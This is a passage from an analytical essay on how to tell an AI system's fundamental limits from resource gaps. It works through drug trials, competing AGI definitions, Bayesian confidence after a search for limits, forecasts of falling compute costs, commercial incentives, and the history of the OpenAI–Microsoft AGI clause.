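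Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a general account of such delays in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, then considers what would still hold it back. More intelligence would help little where something else is scarce, just as an air force with plenty of pilots and too few planes gains little from training another pilot.

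The essay lists five constraints: the outside world moves at its own speed, data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits restrict what anyone can do, and physical laws can't be broken. In biology, the first three are closely connected. Experiments can take weeks on cells and months on animals, and the results are often noisy because so much else is happening in the body. Many experiments also build on earlier ones, so the developer can't run them all at once.

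Amodei nevertheless expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. A small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of the field's progress, and Amodei thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. Clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months, and Amodei argues that two months would have been enough.

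Weak drugs need larger trials because halving a drug's benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. The published confidence intervals for rentosertib imply that patients' changes in lung capacity had a standard deviation of about 180 ml. With that much variation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a benefit at the usual 5% significance level would need about 9 patients in each group if the drug added 240 ml compared with placebo, about 35 if it added 120 ml, and about 140 if it added 60 ml.

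A more effective drug does not make safety easier to establish. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If a side effect takes two years to appear, detecting it takes at least two years. COVID vaccines were also a favourable case because infections in a pandemic soon show whether a vaccine protects people, whereas IPF trials usually follow patients for a year.

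A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei assumes AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for years. A far more capable system might get around obstacles that look fixed to us. Amodei anticipates this objection in his essay and argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. The objection matters for forecasts of medical progress, but less for this test, which only requires a system to match a drug company.

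Brockman gave a shorter timetable at the WSJ Tech conference in November 2026, where he predicted "real delivery and real significant strides" in curing diseases over the next 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026). TechSpot was sceptical, noting that people have promised breakthroughs within 12 to 18 months ever since ChatGPT appeared.

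Eighteen months from then is May 2028. A project that started in November 2026 and kept to Insilico's average would have a preclinical candidate in December 2027, leaving five months for animal tests and every human trial. Such a project could not produce an approved drug for a slow disease such as IPF by the deadline. The prediction could still come true, since "strides" could cover progress with drugs already in trials, a fast-acting treatment or a laboratory discovery. If rentosertib succeeded in that period, though, much of the credit would belong to specialised software that predates GPT-6 by years.

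### A third kind of barrier

Suppose a tester allows six months to develop an IPF drug and requires a 52-week trial. Every system would fail, however much compute it had, because even a perfect scientist would have to wait for the trial to finish. A fundamental limit is one that a new kind of system could remove, so this isn't one. It looks like one under the formula in the section on stating the test, because the chance of success is zero at every permitted level of resources.

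If the tester instead allows 15 years, the wait is not a gap of any kind, because the system is only using time that the test permits.

A third verdict, "external barrier", therefore makes sense for obstacles that would stop any system with the same resources, including the human organisation used for comparison. The tester can identify such a barrier by imagining that an excellent drug company takes over the project with the same budget and deadline. If the company would have to wait just as long, the delay is not evidence about the AI's ability.

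An external barrier should not count for or against the system. The tester should set a time limit at least as long as the drug company would need, judge the system's decisions in the meantime, and leave the verdict on the drug open until the results arrive. An open verdict should not be treated as a pass, because rentosertib may work or fail in phase 3, and anyone who says it lacks only time is assuming that it works.

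This third verdict would be easy to abuse, so the tester should apply it only to the part of a delay that nobody could avoid. In a three-year trial, one year of follow-up may be external. Slow recruitment may be due to a shortage of money or access, which a larger budget could fix. If the system has to repeat the trial because it chose a poor dose, the system caused the extra delay. Amodei similarly divides the time for the COVID vaccines, estimating that about two months were unavoidable and seven were due to how institutions work.

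Permission to treat patients is a form of access, like the signature on a shop's lease. But if a regulator rejects an application because the evidence is poor, the system has failed.

### Whether prediction could replace trials

Someone who thinks intelligence is what matters could reply that researchers wait to see what happens to patients only because they can't predict it, and that a system that could predict it would not have to wait. Amodei makes a modest version of this argument. He suggests that AI could develop better cell and animal experiments, or even simulations, which would reduce the number of attempts in humans.

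The IPF trials already save time by measuring lung capacity over a year instead of waiting several years to see how long patients live. This relies on a prediction that people who keep more of their lung capacity will do better. If a system found a reliable sign of benefit that appeared after four weeks, it could shorten trials further. Part of what now looks like an external barrier would then turn out to be a gap in knowledge.

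Replacing trials altogether would require far more accurate predictions than anyone has demonstrated. AI-discovered drugs have failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs, although their developers presumably expected them to work. Scores on computer tests are also a poor substitute for trials. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI reported that a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, improved predictably on such tests as it grew, but warned that they are "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean more useful proteins.

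More compute might not be enough to improve the predictions. If nobody has measured how a type of drug affects a particular organ over ten years, the system lacks the data it needs, like the model with too few turbine breakdowns to learn from. Collecting those data would again take years. A system clever enough to infer the drug's effect from existing biological data would avoid this wait, but nobody knows whether those data contain enough information.

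Regulators would also need a reason to trust the predictions. To be 95% confident that a system is wrong less than 5% of the time, they would need about 59 correct predictions in a row, because a system with a 5% error rate would do that only about one time in 20. At least at the beginning, checking each prediction would require a completed trial.

Researchers could start now, at little cost, with trials already under way. Before a drug's results came out, they could give a model everything known about the drug, ask which doses would beat the placebo, and record its answers. Admilparant would be a good case for a model whose training ended before October 2026. The model could still be lucky if it predicted that the lower dose would succeed and the higher one would not. But if it got dozens of such results right, and did better than experienced drug developers given the same information, that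 record would justify a shorter trial for its next drug.

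## What a pass would mean for AGI claims and forecasts

On the evidence so far, GPT-6 Astra has neither passed the test nor failed it. The AI shopkeepers in San Francisco and Stockholm run on other companies' models, and no general model has yet taken charge of developing a drug. But nobody has reported an Astra failure that persisted despite better harnesses, repeated attempts and more compute, so there is no good case for a fundamental limit either. On launch day, Axios wrote that it remained to be seen whether Astra could do advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

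A pass in a later trial would mean that the system needs only more resources, within the stated ceiling, to close its remaining gaps at the chosen tasks. People would probably then claim that AGI exists, or that the gaps will close by a certain year, but both claims need further argument.

### How other criteria judge Astra

The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposals and found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Besides OpenAI's charter and Google DeepMind's levels, four proposals are especially useful for comparison.

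*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores a model on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, such as reasoning, vision and memory, each worth 10% of the total. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, calls an agent a "minimal AGI" if it can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet at the end of 2024 about ten varied tasks and proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

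| Criterion | What it requires | Astra's position | What it counts that the test ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Open | How much of all paid work a system can do |
| DeepMind's levels | A stated level of skill across many non-physical tasks | At least "Emerging" | Degrees of skill |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' profile | Full marks on ten abilities | Open | Each ability separately, without workarounds |
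| Chollet's efficiency | Learning new skills from little experience | Strong on ARC-AGI-3, less clear elsewhere | The knowledge and practice behind each skill |
| Legg's minimal AGI | The thinking that people can typically do | Open; Legg still speaks of it as yet to come | Easy tasks |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Success at eight of ten | Not shown | Specific skills, such as following a film |

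The other six count only what a system can already do, while the test also counts what it could do with more resources. A model could therefore pass the test today without yet qualifying as AGI under any of the six.

GDPval, a collection of work from 44 occupations, is probably the benchmark closest to the charter's standard, but EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra. A good GDPval score would not establish how well Astra could run a company. Few people run companies for a living, so a system could outperform humans at most paid work and still be a poor chief executive.

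DeepMind's levels allow a system to be general without being very good. METR's *AGI*, a short guide to definitions, explains that "Emerging" means matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks, and "Superhuman" means outperforming all skilled people. ChatGPT and Gemini had already qualified as "Emerging". Someone who uses the levels can accept that AGI has arrived and still be unimpressed, as the consultancy Forrester was in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. The test has no intermediate results, so a system that comes close to an expert's success rate gets the same result as one that never succeeds, unless the tester also reports the rate.

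The profile is stricter than the test about memory. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a huge context window as a workaround that can hide this weakness, while the test would count it as part of the system. The total score can be misleading, though, because a model with full marks for the other nine abilities and zero for long-term memory would score 90% but could not run a company for long unless a harness compensated. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by reserving the term AGI for a score of 100%.

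Chollet's criterion treats cost differently. OpenAI's o3 cost about $30 per puzzle on the first version of ARC-AGI in an efficient mode and could cost about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. A tester who allowed $3,000 per puzzle would count both as successes, but someone who measures efficiency would be much less impressed by the second. Astra used few actions on ARC-AGI-3, but Chollet's definition also considers what a system knew beforehand, and Astra had far more training than any human player.

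Legg's criterion exposes a weakness in the test, which covers only the hardest things people do. A person who can develop a medicine can almost certainly follow a recipe, but AI systems are less predictable. Scientific American describes Moravec's paradox, an observation from 1988 that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and the reverse. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age, "I'd eat my hat" if Astra did not fail at some trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. If Walsh is right, a system might run a company well and still not be a minimal AGI. A tester who wants to claim generality should add a varied set of easy tasks.

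Marcus and Brundage's list has some of this variety. It includes following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing, when Astra came out, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may already be out of date for one task, turning ordinary written proofs into a form a computer can check. OpenAI disclosed within days that Astra had done this with the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, although one proof, however hard, does not show that it can handle arbitrary proofs.

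Forrester objects that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. They include writing prize-worthy books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, which almost no human could do. The same objection applies to a test that requires a system to build a very large company.

### From "no limit found" to "no limit exists"

Someone defending an AGI claim may point out that people have looked for fundamental limits in the system and found none. This is stronger evidence the more likely the search was to find a limit if there was one.

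If 50 of 100 systems have a fundamental limit at some task, a search that detects half of real limits will catch 25 of them. It will find nothing in the other 75 systems, 50 of which have no limit. A tester who began with even odds and found nothing should therefore be 67% confident that no limit exists. A search that detects 90% of real limits would catch 45 systems and leave 55, of which 50 have no limit, so confidence would rise to 91%.

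In general, if q is the tester's initial confidence that there is no limit, and d is the chance that the search would detect a real one, then after a search that finds nothing:

confidence that no limit exists = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − d))

| Initial confidence | Search detects 50% of limits | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 80% | 89% | 98% | over 99% |

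Two reasonable people can therefore disagree about the same search results. Someone who initially gave a 20% chance that the system has no fundamental limit should still think a limit more likely than not after a search that detects half of real limits finds none. The table also assumes that the search never reports a limit that isn't there. In practice, testers have mistaken failures caused by unsolvable puzzles and poor test harnesses for limits, so a reported limit needs checking too.

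If a tester explains every failure as a lack of resources, d is zero, because the search could not have reached any other verdict. Confidence therefore does not change, no matter how many tasks the tester tried.

One way to estimate d is to give the search team systems with known defects, such as a model whose harness secretly discards every tenth note, and count how many defects the team finds. If it finds nine out of ten, the best estimate of d is 90%. But ten defects are a small sample, and the true figure could be as low as about 55%. In that case, starting from even odds, a pass would justify only 69% confidence that the system has no fundamental limits. Real limits may also be harder to find than planted ones.

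The early search for Astra's limits was probably weaker than the amount of testing suggests. Marcus complained that enthusiasts had received advance access while sceptics had not, and people who expect a limit are usually the most likely to find one. He also expected Astra to have problems in open-ended work and to perform best where answers can be verified, which is mostly what benchmarks cover.

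Some limits also take time to appear. Astra had been out for only three months by early December 2026, so d was zero for any weakness that appears only in the eighth month of running a business. The tester should therefore estimate d separately for each kind of limit, because a large set of mathematics problems may reveal nearly every limit in mathematics but none in managing staff.

Further searches help if they use different methods. Two independent searches that each detect half of real limits together detect 75%, so if both find nothing, confidence that there are no limits rises from 50% to 80%. If both teams use the same tasks and harness, they may miss the same limits, and the second search may add nothing. Voting on the Tower of Hanoi had the same weakness when errors repeated.

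Confidence about one task also does not carry over to all the others. Suppose that, for each of ten kinds of work, a tester is 91% confident that a system has no limit. If the limits were independent, the chance that it had none at all would be 0.91^10, or about 39%. The true figure may be higher because limits probably tend to occur together. Poor memory, for example, would damage many kinds of work. Still, someone who has tested a system on two tasks needs a separate argument before calling it general.

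### Putting a date on a resource gap

When a system can do a task but costs too much, the tester can estimate when it will become affordable. Let C be what success costs now, B the user's budget, and f the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C / f^t. It equals the budget when f^t = C / B, so:

t = log(C / B) / log(f)

Halperin's playlists give an example, again with invented figures. If it costs $5,000 for a model to move them reliably and the user would pay $50, the gap is 100-fold. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the gap closes in log(100) / log(13), or about 1.8 years. A 1,000-fold gap takes about 2.7 years to close at that rate, and about five years if costs fall fourfold a year.

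The 13-fold figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes how the group tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for example, o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

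The average hides large differences. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell faster in mathematics than in games, and much faster soon after a system first reached a score than two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition lowers the price. The estimates that *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites for two sets of mathematics problems, MATH 500 and AIME 2024, differ by a factor of more than seven.

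| Basis for the rate | Yearly fall in cost | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Score that a system has just reached | 75-fold | 1.6 |
| MATH 500 | 24.5-fold | 2.2 |
| Average of Epoch AI's five benchmarks | 13-fold | 2.7 |
| Game-based puzzles | 7- to 10-fold | 3.0 to 3.5 |
| Score first reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | 4.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.23-fold | 5.9 |

The first row is too optimistic for a gap this large, because the initial rate does not last. If the fall slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years and then stays there, the gap closes in a little under three years.

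A large error in the estimated gap can shift the forecast date by only a year or two. If the tester thinks the gap is 1,000-fold and it is really 10,000-fold, the date is 0.9 years later at a 13-fold yearly fall, or 1.7 years later at a fourfold one. The choice of rate often matters more, since the rates in the table give dates that span more than four years.

Budgets can grow as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a developer's budget for a task grew fourfold a year while the cost fell 13-fold, the gap would shrink 52-fold a year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about 1.7 years. Budgets could not grow that fast for long. Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and another 1.7 years of fourfold growth would take that to more than $400 billion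 a year.

### Why a benchmark trend may not carry over

The estimate depends on the task getting cheaper at the same rate as the benchmark, and there are several reasons to doubt that running a company will do so.

Costs have fallen mostly because one model replaced another, as when GPT-5.6 Luna matched o3. A date calculated from this trend applies to a class of systems and cannot be used to predict when a particular model will succeed. If one of the later models counts as a new kind of system, the trend also includes the removal of limits the tester would have called fundamental.

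Real work also has costs besides the model's computation. A reader named Mira, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, listed retries, the software around the model, checking, and the person who approves the result, and expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. For example, the shop that Luna manages in San Francisco spent about $26,000 on AI and about $30,000 on rent over roughly four months. If the AI cost fell 13-fold to $2,000, the combined cost would fall only from $56,000 to $32,000, a factor of 1.75.

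Another commenter, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall in prices comes from subsidies, since AI companies can sell at a loss while investors pay the difference. If subsidies explain part of the decline, prices could level off or rise when investors want a profit, even if the technology keeps improving. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and leave open whether the trend will continue.

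High scores may also be a poor guide to real ability. David Rein of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, told Science News in early 2025 that companies' benchmark results "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world", though they can be useful for comparing models. Benchmarks mostly consist of separate problems with known answers, while a manager often has to work out what the problem is and whether it is worth solving. Cutting the cost of reaching a given score on business questions by a factor of 1,000 would not bring the shop closer to making a profit if the model still could not decide what to sell.

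To avoid these problems, the tester should measure the cost of the task itself at least twice, preferably over a year or more. For a small company, this would mean recording the full cost of each month in which the system met the standard, including staff time and mistakes. Two measurements give a rate of change, but a third is needed to check whether that rate is steady. The estimate also covers only gaps that money can close. Cheaper compute would not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for a year.

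### Why a fundamental limit has no such date

The formula requires C, the cost at which the system succeeds. A system with a fundamental limit fails at every permitted level of resources, so C is unknown and the formula can't be applied. If the system later succeeds at ten times the resource ceiling, the formula can then be applied.

Removing a limit that more resources cannot remove requires an invention, and trends in the price of compute don't predict when an invention will arrive. A commenter on *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, considered continual learning a problem of architecture that scaling would not fix, and thought a great solution might take six months or six years. The history of neural networks doesn't narrow that range much. The method for training hidden layers became widely known 17 years after Minsky and Papert's book on perceptrons, and researchers were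 still working on catastrophic forgetting 37 years after describing it.

People can still forecast inventions, but only from other evidence, such as how many researchers are working on the problem and whether partial solutions are improving. AI might also speed up the work, since METR's guide mentions that systems short of AGI could automate much of AI research. If so, some fundamental limits could disappear sooner than some resource gaps. A 1,000-fold resource gap might take five years to close, while an AI system doing research might find a new learning method within a year. A tester who finds a fundamental limit therefore should not present that verdict as a forecast that the limit will take a long time to overcome.

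*AGI is Here* shows how easily a forecast can blur the difference between a fundamental limit and a lack of resources. It claims that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could already do most of what AGI requires, and attributes their inability to make a peanut butter sandwich mainly to their harnesses. It says that with a few weeks and "some advances in robotics", the models could make one, perhaps using millions of tokens. The formula could include the tokens because they have a price, but the advances in robotics have none, and the test is supposed to determine whether they require a new kind of system.

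### Whether commercial interest undermines the verdict

A verdict of "resource gap" benefits companies that sell models or compute, because customers and investors can conclude that the remedy is to buy more. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people who say they are building it, or the beliefs of a fringe following. The September declarations by Brockman and Huang fit this pattern. OpenAI was then preparing for a potential $850 billion stock flotation, according to Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026). Forrester reported that Marcus called Huang's post an attempt at a "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

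The objection is right that such statements are weak evidence by themselves. If a company would call every gap a matter of scale whether or not that was true, its saying so should not change anyone's mind.

But the claim can be true or false whoever makes it. Anyone who claims that a system lacks only resources is predicting that it will succeed once it has them, and an independent tester can check by supplying them. OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming ARC-AGI-3's standard harness for its models' poor scores, but its motive no longer mattered much once ARC Prize confirmed in its own runs that Astra did far better with a harness that preserved its reasoning.

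This reply works only if outsiders can carry out the check. A seller who says that more compute will help, but doesn't say how much, has made a prediction nobody can refute. If the necessary run costs $100 million, perhaps only the seller can afford it. Outsiders also need problems the developer has not seen. Science News reported that OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to its problems while developing o3, which cast doubt on o3's score. In the same article, José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, complained that many developers publish a single accuracy figure instead of showing which questions a model got wrong. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the model's errors repeat.

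Past forecasts are another way to check how far interest distorts judgement. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Most forecasters underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. Leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to allow six to 18 months for anything the leaders promised in six.

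So anyone who dismissed the companies' forecasts as self-interested would have made worse predictions over that period. This is evidence in the companies' favour, but it comes from a time of fast progress, when someone who always predicts "soon" will look well informed. It also shows only how quickly abilities arrived, not whether company leaders would recognise a fundamental limit or admit to one.

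Critics have interests too. Hanna and Bender recommend their own book on AI hype at the end of their essay, and Marcus has a public bet that depends on AI falling short. The best remedy is for both sides to commit to a result in advance. A company that considers a gap a matter of scale could publish the task, the amount of compute and the success rate it expects, and let an independent group run the trial. A critic who considers the gap fundamental could name the largest amount of compute at which the system will still fail.

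### What happened to the AGI clause

For several years, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, had a strong financial reason to dispute a premature claim of AGI. Its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

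The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars. The 2023 agreement reportedly used a threshold of about $100 billion in profits instead, which was easier to measure. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which may have given it leverage over Microsoft, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025).

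OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The verdict still mattered, because Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. But Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run until 2032 even if AGI came first, so a declaration could no longer cut Microsoft off from the technology.

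In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later, they removed AGI's effect on the payments. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported this.

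Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" just over four months later. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, which would have had to apply a written definition to Astra. Microsoft would have had good reason to contest a weak case. By September, OpenAI could call a model AGI without affecting its payments to Microsoft or the length of Microsoft's licence. Microsoft had held roughly 27% of OpenAI at the time of the October agreement and remained a major shareholder, so it now stood to gain if investors believed the claim.
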